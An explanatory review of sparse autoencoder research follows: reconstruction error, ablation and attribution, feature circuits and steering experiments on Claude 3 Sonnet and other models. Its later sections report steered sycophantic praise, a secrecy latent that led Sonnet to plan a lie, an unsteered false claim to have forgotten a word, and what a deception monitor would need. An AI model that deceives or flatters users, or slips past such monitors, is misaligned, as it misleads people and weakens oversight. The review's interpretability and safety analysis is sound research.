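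Gao and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, but they considered this misleading. They proposed instead to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations. The estimate was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a small rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in training compute.

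The 10% refers to training compute, not to the share of GPT-4's computation that passes through the latents. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of what GPT-4 does on ordinary text. But the comparison shows that GPT-4's predictions depend a good deal on the part of the activation that the autoencoder's copy leaves out. The autoencoder used TopK, which gives more accurate copies than the L1 penalty at the same L0, so an L1 dictionary of similar size would probably have done worse.

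### Concepts without a latent

The copy lacks some rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested several families of concepts and found that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers only about 60% of London's boroughs. They gave Sonnet a short phrase naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

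Templeton and colleagues repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Once they allowed for the number of working latents, the link between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a latent was much the same in all three dictionaries. Representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore require a dictionary with about a billion working latents. They think their dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude too small, and they believe that finding every feature with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

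A concept can lack its own latent and still be present in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be identified by a latent for large cities that are not capitals together with a latent for places in New York state. A missing latent may therefore have little effect in a substitution experiment, but someone who searches the labels for "New York City" and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that the concept is absent.

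### The reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the difference between an activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction alters the model's output much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, according to *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2*, which builds on his work. If the error were only noise, the two changes should have about the same effect. The result puzzled interpretability researchers, and some described the errors as pathological.

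Part of the explanation may be geometric. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random error of length 1 typically has a component of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ along any given direction. If an autoencoder misses a feature of strength 1, the error has the same length but lies entirely along the feature's direction. If later layers read that direction, the missed feature will affect them about 28 times as much as the random error. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty also produces errors along directions that the model may use. This makes Gurnee's result less surprising, but doesn't show that missed features account for all of it.

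It is also unclear whether larger dictionaries could remove the error completely. Gao and colleagues fitted curves of reconstruction error against the number of latents, and the fit was much better when the curves could level off above zero. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that a small number of directions can't describe. Gurnee's result makes it unlikely that the error is all noise.

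An autoencoder trained on activations alone also tends to miss features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output. Suppose one feature has strength 10 and changes the score of the next token by 0.1 per unit, while another has strength 1 and changes it by 5 per unit. The training loss penalises missing the first feature a hundred times more, because it adds 100 to the squared error rather than 1, even though missing the second changes the score by 5 rather than 1. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) try to correct this by training the dictionary with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation.

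Most experiments on single latents keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When Templeton and colleagues changed a latent in Sonnet, they split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, altered the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. This isolates the latent's effect, but the model still has access to everything the dictionary missed.

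### Single latents in a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, the effect of a latent can be calculated almost directly. If latent $i$ has value $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, its contribution to the scores of all possible next tokens is approximately

$$f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ maps the MLP activation back to the residual stream, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ maps the residual stream to token scores. Doubling a latent's value roughly doubles its contribution to the scores through these two matrices, whatever the values of the other latents. The relationship would be exact without layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream between the two matrices.

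Bricken and colleagues found that, for the Arabic-script latent, this calculation gave nearly every token a contribution close to zero. A small, separate group of tokens, mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them, had large positive contributions. The calculation could still have overstated the latent's importance if, for example, the latent was active only where other latents had already made Arabic very unlikely.

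Another test was to ablate the latent on real text, by subtracting its contribution throughout a passage and letting the model finish its computation. In one short Arabic passage, every token in Arabic script became harder to predict, while the full stop became easier. The only tokens that the latent had been making less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the latent was more active.

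The DNA latent is active on the apostrophe and hyphen in the string "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but indicate that a DNA sequence is about to start. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed, so this activation was useful to the model, although an interpretation based purely on DNA letters would have counted it as a mistake.

These examples show that a label can describe both when a latent is active and what it does. However, Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to check, and the model had only one layer.

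### Single latents in a deep model

In a deeper model, later layers can combine latents in ways that hide their effects. Suppose a later layer computes $\min(a + b,\,1)$ from two latents, $a$ and $b$, that both equal 1. The result is 1. Ablating either latent alone leaves it at 1, so each seems to have no effect, but ablating both reduces it to 0.

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that act as intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it correctly, the model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California and then to Sacramento. They measured each latent's effect on $m$, the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Albany", the most likely wrong capital.

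Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every active latent at every token. Attribution is a faster approximation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,\left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,m$ describes how $m$ responds to a very small change in the activation in any direction. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all latents at once. The method assumes that the response stays the same as $f_i$ falls to 0, which is often but not always roughly true. In the example with $a$ and $b$, if $b$ were only 0.5, a small change in $a$ would not change the result, so the attribution of $a$ would be zero, although ablating $a$ would lower the result from 1 to 0.5.

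The five latents with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. In a control prompt that asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Their influence in the first prompt therefore came from the question and not just from the mention of Bryant.

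The latents with the largest ablation effects were mostly not the most active ones. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, and the California latent ranked 97th. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the strongest attributions. Templeton and colleagues also measured correlations on two prompts, this one and one about a man named John who wants to be alone. Ablation effects had a correlation of 0.12 with activation and about 0.81 with attribution.

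A correlation of 0.12 means that activation strength accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ablation effects, so reading the labels of the most active latents is a poor way to follow a model's reasoning. In the prompt about John, the most active latents included one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". The two that contributed most to the model's choice of "sad" over "happy" responded to a need for solitude and to expressions of sadness. The labels were useful in both examples, but only after the researchers had found which latents most affected the output.

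Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they replaced "Albany" with other wrong answers, the method sometimes picked out latents for trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, the important latents mainly reflected the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. The team suspects that the model does the relevant work there before or after the middle layer. The example shows that readable latents can carry steps of a computation, but not how often they do.

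Two broader measurements suggest that latents matter more to the model than arbitrary directions do. Lindsey's 2024 study of how strongly latents influence a model's behaviour found, as *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* describes it, that moving an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than moving it in a random one. Gao and colleagues measured how many predictions each latent affects. They ablated latents in GPT-2 small one at a time, recorded the changes in score for every possible token at up to 16 positions, and calculated

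$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is one change in score and $N$ is the number of changes. If a latent changed a tenth of the scores equally and left the rest alone, the result would be 0.1. The latents scored 10 to 14%, while single entries of the residual stream scored 60%, close to the value for random changes. The latents' effects were clearly more focused. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so 10% is still equivalent to about 5,000 tokens at each position, far more than a short label would suggest.

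### Circuits made of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested how much of a behaviour a small set of latents can account for. They trained separate L1 autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then looked for circuits, small sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, in this case subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like does", for example, the model has to ignore the nearer plural noun, "managers".

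"Sparse Feature Circuits" used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each latent, it estimated how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the latent took its value from the other sentence, and it kept the latents with large effects. It also treated the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as possible parts of a circuit, so that a circuit could include what the autoencoders had missed.

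To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured the preference for the right verb, $m(C)$. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part at its average. This resembles the loss recovered, but the baseline is less destructive. A model running on averages can still tell that a verb should come next, so the circuit gets credit only for information about the particular sentence.

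A circuit of fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing just a few parts of the circuit eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. Human raters also found the latents in such circuits easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones.

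The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of the vectors they studied, including entries of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. They did not test the neurons inside the MLP layers, where the nonlinearity gives each one its own role. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also suggests a more favourable view of neurons.

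The error terms are a more serious complication. Each error term is a whole vector, so counting it as one part makes the circuits look smaller than they are. The errors accounted for only 1 to 15% of the activations' variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

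The circuit the researchers analysed in most detail had 86 parts, few enough to label by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the clause's end, and a third group promotes the matching verb forms. This algorithm is plausible and readable, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so about four-fifths of the model's performance depended on parts outside it.

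### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

The same method gave Marks and colleagues their best evidence that people can predict a latent's effects. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers found 67 latents that the classifier relied on. A person judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, many because they concerned gender, and the researchers ablated those 55.

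They tested the results on biographies in which each profession had equal numbers of men and women. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of profession and gender, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
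| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 latents chosen by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the latents the person chose worked as well as removing those with the largest measured influence on gender, and better for the worst group. If the person had misinterpreted what the latents did, removing them would have damaged the classification of professions or left the gender shortcut in place. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works. This makes the method less necessary for this task but does not weaken it as evidence about the latents.

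However, the interface showed the person both the texts that activate each latent and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the latent was ablated. The experiment therefore supports interpretations based on both kinds of evidence, but doesn't show that the usual labels, written from activating texts alone, would have been enough. It also covers only one shortcut in a very small language model.

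### Reading a latent's role from the weights

A label based on the texts that activate a latent gives no direct information about what the latent does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to get this information from the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, without using any text. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces token scores, much as Bricken and colleagues had done in their one-layer model, and checked whether the ten tokens the latent promoted most were related. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

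In Gemma 2, 24.0% of the latents in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model passed this test. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers depends much less on that choice. In Gemma 2, latents that pass are most common near the beginning and end of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are almost absent from the early layers and make up more than half of the latents in the last one. Many of Llama's early latents have encoder weights that match particular input tokens, so they are easier to describe by what they detect than by what they make the model write.

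Other latents influence which tokens the next layer draws information from. Each head in an attention block computes a query and a key for every token, and it draws information from the earlier tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. A latent can change the query or the key. In every layer, Liu and Deng found latents whose directions would focus a head's attention on a few other latents, or attract attention from several. In Gemma 2, the latents with the most influence on attention tended not to promote a coherent set of tokens.

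They checked both kinds of prediction by ablation. On the text that most activated each latent, they compared the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating another latent that was active at the same place and had a similar decoder length. In 88 to 100% of pairs, ablating a latent that had passed the token test changed the score of its top token more than ablating the comparison latent did. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of the comparison latents for latents predicted to affect queries, and 9 to 37 times for those predicted to affect keys.

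These large differences support the view that many latents have a real function in the model. But each test measured only the effect that the weights predicted, on the text where the latent activated most strongly. That effect may not be the latent's main one, and it may differ in other texts.

Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, give reason to doubt the second point. They studied how a latent's effects vary with context, and found that few latents in any of the autoencoder designs they tested had a consistent effect along a single direction. Latents for fixed information, such as facts about a person or place, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Latents involved in context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. Some latents with clear descriptions of when they are active had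 weak or unexpected effects on the model. So for most latents, a short label cannot describe a single effect that holds in every context, even if it accurately predicts when the latent will be active.

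## What a steering demonstration can and cannot show

Researchers usually steer with a latent in text where it would have been inactive, then read what the model writes. The results are much easier to understand than the changes in loss that ablation produces. For 24 hours in May 2024, for example, anyone could talk to a version of Claude that turned conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Such results are good evidence about particular directions in a model's activations, but weaker evidence about the dictionaries those directions come from.

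### What clamping adds to an activation

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by changing the residual stream at its middle layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They pass the activation $\mathbf{x}$ through the autoencoder to get its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
2. They compute the error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. They change one latent in the reconstruction from its own value $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$ and leave the others as they were.
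4. They add the error back and let the later layers run on the result.

They do this at every token. The value $c$ is a multiple of the highest value the latent reached on the autoencoder's training data. It can be negative, even though ReLU never outputs a negative value. When $c$ is negative, the procedure subtracts the latent's direction.

Writing the steps as one equation shows how little of the dictionary is involved:

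$$\mathbf{x}' = \left(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + c\,\mathbf{d}_i\right) + \left(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\right) = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, including every other latent, so the procedure adds $(c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activation. Where the clamped latent is inactive, $f_i$ is zero and the procedure adds $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. With a large clamp, $f_i$ hardly matters even where the latent is active. If $c$ is ten times the latent's maximum, $c - f_i$ is between nine and ten times that maximum on any text.

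In an invented example, the activation is (3, 1), and two dictionaries contain a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8). The latent has the value 1 in both, and a researcher clamps it to 6. In the first dictionary, other latents are also active, and the reconstruction before the clamp is close to the activation. In the second, no other latent is active, so the reconstruction before the clamp is just (0.6, 0.8).

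| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (2.5, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Error | (0.5, 0) | (2.4, 0.2) |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| Reconstruction after clamping | (5.5, 5) | (3.6, 4.8) |
| Activation after adding the error back | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |

The second dictionary misses more than half of the activation's squared length of 10, but the later layers receive exactly the same numbers in both cases, so the model would produce the same text.

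A successful steering experiment tests only one direction. It doesn't show whether the other latents are readable, how much the dictionary leaves out, or whether the activation is a sum of a few parts. Substitution experiments test the dictionary as a whole, because they replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and leave out the error.

Large clamps are also less selective than the phrase "clamping one latent" suggests. If the encoder read the altered activation, the sum it computes for another latent $j$ would have changed by

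$$(c - f_i)\,\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i.$$

If $c$ is ten times the clamped latent's usual maximum, a latent for which $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ is only 0.1 would gain about as much as that maximum. The latents with directions closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent's include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Steering strongly along the bridge direction may therefore resemble activating a group of related latents.

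### The demonstrations of 2023 and 2024

The first demonstration used the Arabic-script latent in the one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then generated text that matched their interpretation of the latent.

It was already clear from the weights that the latent favours Arabic characters, so this result adds little. Sonnet has many layers after the one that Templeton and colleagues changed, so the outcomes below would have been harder to calculate.

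| Latent | Value, as a multiple of its maximum | Situation | Effect on Sonnet's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | A conversation in which the latent was inactive | Sonnet identified itself as the bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | A conversation in which the latent was inactive | Sonnet mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Errors in code | 3 | A correct Python function | Sonnet wrote an error message |
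| Errors in code | −5 | A function containing the typo "rihgt" | Sonnet gave the result that the corrected function would have produced |
| Addition | 5 | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | Sonnet gave the answer 3 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" | Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius |
| AI assistants | −2 | The question "Who are you?" | Sonnet answered that it was a person |

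The experiments on code are the most informative because they produced more precise outcomes than a change of subject. When Templeton and colleagues raised the error latent on correct code, Sonnet made up an error message in which Python could not add two integers. Lowering the latent on faulty code had the opposite effect. When they also added a new Python prompt at the end of the faulty code, Sonnet rewrote the function without the typo, though they warn that this depended on details of the prompt given to Sonnet.

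Without steering, Sonnet correctly answered 2. Steering the addition latent changed the number and also produced an explanation that the function returned the sum of its two inputs, although the code contained a multiplication sign.

Clamping the sycophantic praise latent changed how Sonnet responded to a user's false claim to have invented a saying. Normally, Sonnet replied that the saying was an old and well-known idiom. With the latent clamped, it treated the saying as new and praised the user's eloquence, which was consistent with the latent's label.

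The public version of the bridge experiment let people choose their own questions. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the steered model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The range of questions makes it unlikely that the original result depended on one lucky prompt, but the demonstration still covered only a single latent.

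Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That describes the edit fairly, since it changed the activation along one direction, but the effect on behaviour was much less precise. Most replies mentioned the bridge even when it was irrelevant to the question, whereas an ordinary model can discuss the bridge and then move on to other subjects.

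### Why a success counts as a prediction

Templeton and colleagues labelled the latents using texts that activate them, and only then steered Sonnet on texts where the latents were inactive. The labels weren't based on Sonnet's response to steering, so the prediction drawn from each label could have failed.

The autoencoder's training did not use the model's output. If a latent only reflected a pattern in the text, and the model never used that pattern, there would be no particular reason to expect that adding the latent's direction would produce text on the matching subject.

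These predictions were also quite specific. A model can respond to a disturbance in its activations in a huge number of ways, so if the Golden Gate Bridge latent had been mislabelled, Sonnet would have been extremely unlikely to identify itself as that bridge. Choosing the best examples for publication cannot explain such a match. The setting was new to the autoencoder too, since its training data contained none of the conversations used to train Sonnet as an assistant.

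Because a direction can be readable without controlling the model's output, *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls the combination of reading a variable from activations and steering with it a stronger test than either alone. The latents in the table pass both parts, which supports the claim that their labels describe an effect on the output as well as a pattern in the input.

### Values that the latent never takes

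Most of the clamped values in the table are far outside the latent's observed range. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required such values, and they usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically repeated one token indefinitely.

Breakdown at extreme values is easy to understand. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it, so what matters is the activation's direction more than its length. As $c$ grows,

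$$\frac{\mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

approaches $\mathbf{d}_i$ itself (assuming $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1). The layers then receive almost the same input at every token, whatever the prompt. A useful clamp has to be strong enough to change the output and weak enough to leave the prompt legible.

Values within a latent's normal range are usually not enough to steer the model, which is harder to explain. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they change only one latent, which in ordinary text is often active together with several related ones. This is plausible for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents respond to the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases involving "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.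 If later layers respond to the combined effect of these latents, one alone would need an unusually high value to have the same influence.

This explanation accounts for the demonstrations but weakens the idea that each latent is one of the model's own units. If the model normally represents the bridge with five latents together, the latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is only part of that representation. Steering would then show that strongly amplifying one latent can substitute for activating all five.

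*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a related objection to the label. It accepts that the latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but argues that Anthropic's own automated rating classes the median text where the latent is active as "irrelevant" to the bridge. Researchers had chosen the name from the strongest examples and then tested it by setting the latent to ten times its maximum activation. The test therefore supports the label at high activations, where it was already most secure, but does not show what the latent does at its typical, much weaker values.

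A strong push can also produce the right output without putting the model into the state it would normally be in. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this for function vectors, a kind of steering vector that does not come from an autoencoder. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added it to prompts with shuffled answers, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task.

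The effective steering vectors were much longer than the change that correct demonstrations naturally make to the activation at the same layer. The vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense, and 26 times as long in a Llama model translating into Spanish. These vectors produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying the activations from a correct prompt into that layer and every later one. Copying the activation at that layer alone produced less than 2%, and a vector of natural size was similarly ineffective.

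The results from Shih and colleagues show that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation, so large clamps are poor evidence about how a model represents something in ordinary use. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well in them, so their figures do not measure how common this is. SAE latents also may not behave the same way.

### What the model uses without steering

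Steering tests whether raising a latent is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not whether the latent is necessary for it. The model might normally produce the same output by a route that doesn't involve the latent. Ablating a latent when it is active at an ordinary value tests for necessity, and this has given good results for some latents, such as those for California and the Lakers in Sonnet's answer about Kobe Bryant.

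The experiment with a negative clamp comes closer to ablation than the others. The error latent was active on the faulty function, and when Templeton and colleagues lowered it, Sonnet no longer predicted an error. But they set the latent to −5 times its maximum, which pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction, so the result doesn't show that setting the latent to zero would have been enough.

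There is more evidence about how Sonnet ordinarily uses the addition latent. Templeton and colleagues found that the latent, at its natural value, had one of the ten strongest attributions when Sonnet worked out the result of code containing an addition function. Together, this finding and the steering result support a role in addition better than either does alone.

Shih and colleagues also demonstrate a more convincing intervention. They trained models to track the state of a puzzle through a series of moves. They then altered a model's internal representation of the current state, without changing the state written in the text, and let the model process the next move. If the edit changed the state the model was tracking, the model should apply the move to the new state, and a different move should lead to a different answer.

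The model did this in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answers changed to match. An edit that merely favoured one particular answer would not have had this effect.

Steering the same model with a function vector also appeared to work, producing the desired next state in 64% of new examples in the first version of the puzzle. However, only about 6 to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the researchers had identified as holding the state. The output alone is not enough to determine whether later layers converted the rest into a change of state or the vector influenced the answer by another route.

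The addition latent comes closest to this standard among the Sonnet demonstrations, because the right answer under steering depends on the numbers in the code. But the inputs were 1 and 2, and their sum, 3, is also the next number in the sequence. Sonnet's explanation makes addition the more likely reading. Inputs of 4 and 7 would have distinguished addition from counting much more clearly, since addition gives 11 and counting on from 7 gives 8.

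Behaviour also cannot single out one direction as the cause. For small changes to an activation, the resulting change in the output scores is roughly $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength, and $J$ a matrix that describes how sensitive each score is to each part of the activation. If some direction $\mathbf{v}_0$ has no effect on the scores, so that $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then

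$$J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v}.$$

Two vectors that point in different directions can steer a model equally well, although at most one of them can be the direction by which the model represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that outputs alone cannot determine a steering vector. They also tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, and found that adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector barely changed how strongly the outputs showed the trait.

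The experiments are less persuasive than the algebra. Most random directions have little effect on a model, so adding one should rarely matter. In another test, two vectors for sentiment in Llama had similar effects even though they pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54. Similar outputs could mean that both vectors steer well or that neither does much, and measuring the difference between the outputs doesn't show which. The algebra is still enough to support the point about latents. Training an autoencoder selects a direction for reconstruction and sparsity, and successful steering cannot confirm that this direction is exactly right.

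### No failure rate

The evidence that latents are readable includes random samples from both the one-layer model and Sonnet, but the 2023 and 2024 papers report no random sample for steering. Templeton and colleagues describe a few successes out of millions of latents and do not say how many they tried and failed to steer with. Their examples show that some latents work as labelled, but are not enough to estimate how many do.

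The researchers could also adjust the steering strength for each latent, and they found that different latents needed different strengths. They then compared the steered output with the normal output and judged whether the change fitted the label. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement for the bridge latent, but with a broader label, such as agreement or empathy, a reader who knows the label may see it in many different replies. A fairer test would fix the prompts and strengths in advance and hide the label from the judges. Later studies that measured steering across many latents did some of this.

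A long reply can also exaggerate a latent's influence. Bricken and colleagues describe latents that make certain tokens more likely, which then activate the same latents again. Their base64 latent, for example, favours tokens that continue a base64 string. In a steered conversation, the first mention of a bridge becomes part of the model's input, and an unsteered model given that opening might well continue on the same subject. The number of sentences about the bridge is therefore a poor measure of how much the clamp affected each token.

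### Comparing latents with vectors from a few examples

If steering tests only a direction, a direction found without a dictionary might work just as well. Templeton and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction in seven cases. To find a direction without a dictionary, they took one or two texts containing a concept and one or two without it, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and subtracted the second group's average from the first's. They then added this vector to Sonnet's activations and adjusted its strength by hand until they were convinced that they had not missed any interesting effect.

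The vectors steered about as well as the latents in two cases, awareness of gender bias and agreement. In the other five, including sycophancy and errors in code, only the latents changed the output usefully. The researchers also looked at the texts that most strongly activated the vectors' directions, and could not interpret any of the directions.

The selection of cases favoured the latents. Templeton and colleagues included only concepts for which steering with a latent had already succeeded, so the comparison cannot reveal cases where a simple vector works and no latent does. They call the comparison qualitative, and they did not vary the steering strengths systematically.

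The vectors were also at a disadvantage because they came from so few texts. The difference between two texts includes everything that distinguishes them, such as their length, tone and choice of words. If these accidental differences are independent from one pair of texts to the next, averaging over $n$ pairs reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 pairs for each trait, which would reduce the accidental differences to about a seventh of their typical size for one pair.

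Templeton and colleagues accept that simple vectors may do as well as latents or better when more examples are available. They think the dictionary is mainly useful for suggesting directions that nobody had thought to look for. Training it takes a lot of compute, but afterwards a researcher can often find a suitable latent with a single prompt instead of a new set of examples for each concept. The five cases are fair evidence of that convenience, but weak evidence that autoencoders find better steering directions than other methods.

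### Representing a lie and telling one

The steering demonstrations that sound most relevant to safety are also the easiest to overinterpret. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for secrecy to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can cause deceptive text, but not that Sonnet deceives anyone without steering, or that the latent would be active if it did. The training text of any large model contains many stories about liars, so the model needs some way to represent lying even if it never lies.

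In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word. Without steering, it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer that still has the word in its input. The researchers noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer.

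The second result fits its label well, but the first is harder to count as a successful prediction, because someone given a label about inner conflict could just as easily have predicted hesitation or a more elaborate excuse. Steering either of two latents with different meanings corrected the statement, so the correction does not show which of them, if either, was involved in producing the false claim.

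Latents about dangerous or dishonest behaviour can be active for innocent reasons. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself, the active latents included one for AI escaping human control and another for people insincerely saying they are fine. The researchers warn against inferring from this that the model has malicious goals. A latent for harmful AI might, for example, be active while the model generates an explanation that its developers trained it to be harmless.

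A monitor for deception would need a latent that is active when the model deceives and inactive when it only writes about deception. Testing for such a latent requires examples of both, with the latent left at its natural value. Clamping the latent overrides the value that the monitor would read.

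## How steering performs when it is measured across many latents

The demonstrations of 2023 and 2024 showed that some latents steer a model as their labels suggest, but not how often this happens. Since late 2024, researchers have steered with dozens or hundreds of latents, scored the results on standard tests and compared them with simpler methods. Latents chosen by their labels did much worse than the demonstrations had suggested, but did better when researchers also considered each latent's effect on the output.

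### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is the closest follow-up to the demonstrations. The researchers took 29 latents from the largest L1 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with labels about social bias and political ideology. They steered with each latent at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion.

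For all 29 latents, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. A test on medical research gave similar results. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used a strength of 10 times the latent's maximum activation. If the two scales are the same and the bridge latent is typical, the steered model had probably lost some of its general knowledge.

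Within the usable range, steering often had large effects:

| Label of the latent | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | Up 13% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | Age bias | Down 17% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Answers opposing abortion | Up 50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Answers opposing abortion | Down 47% |
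| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Answers opposing immigration | Up 21.6% |
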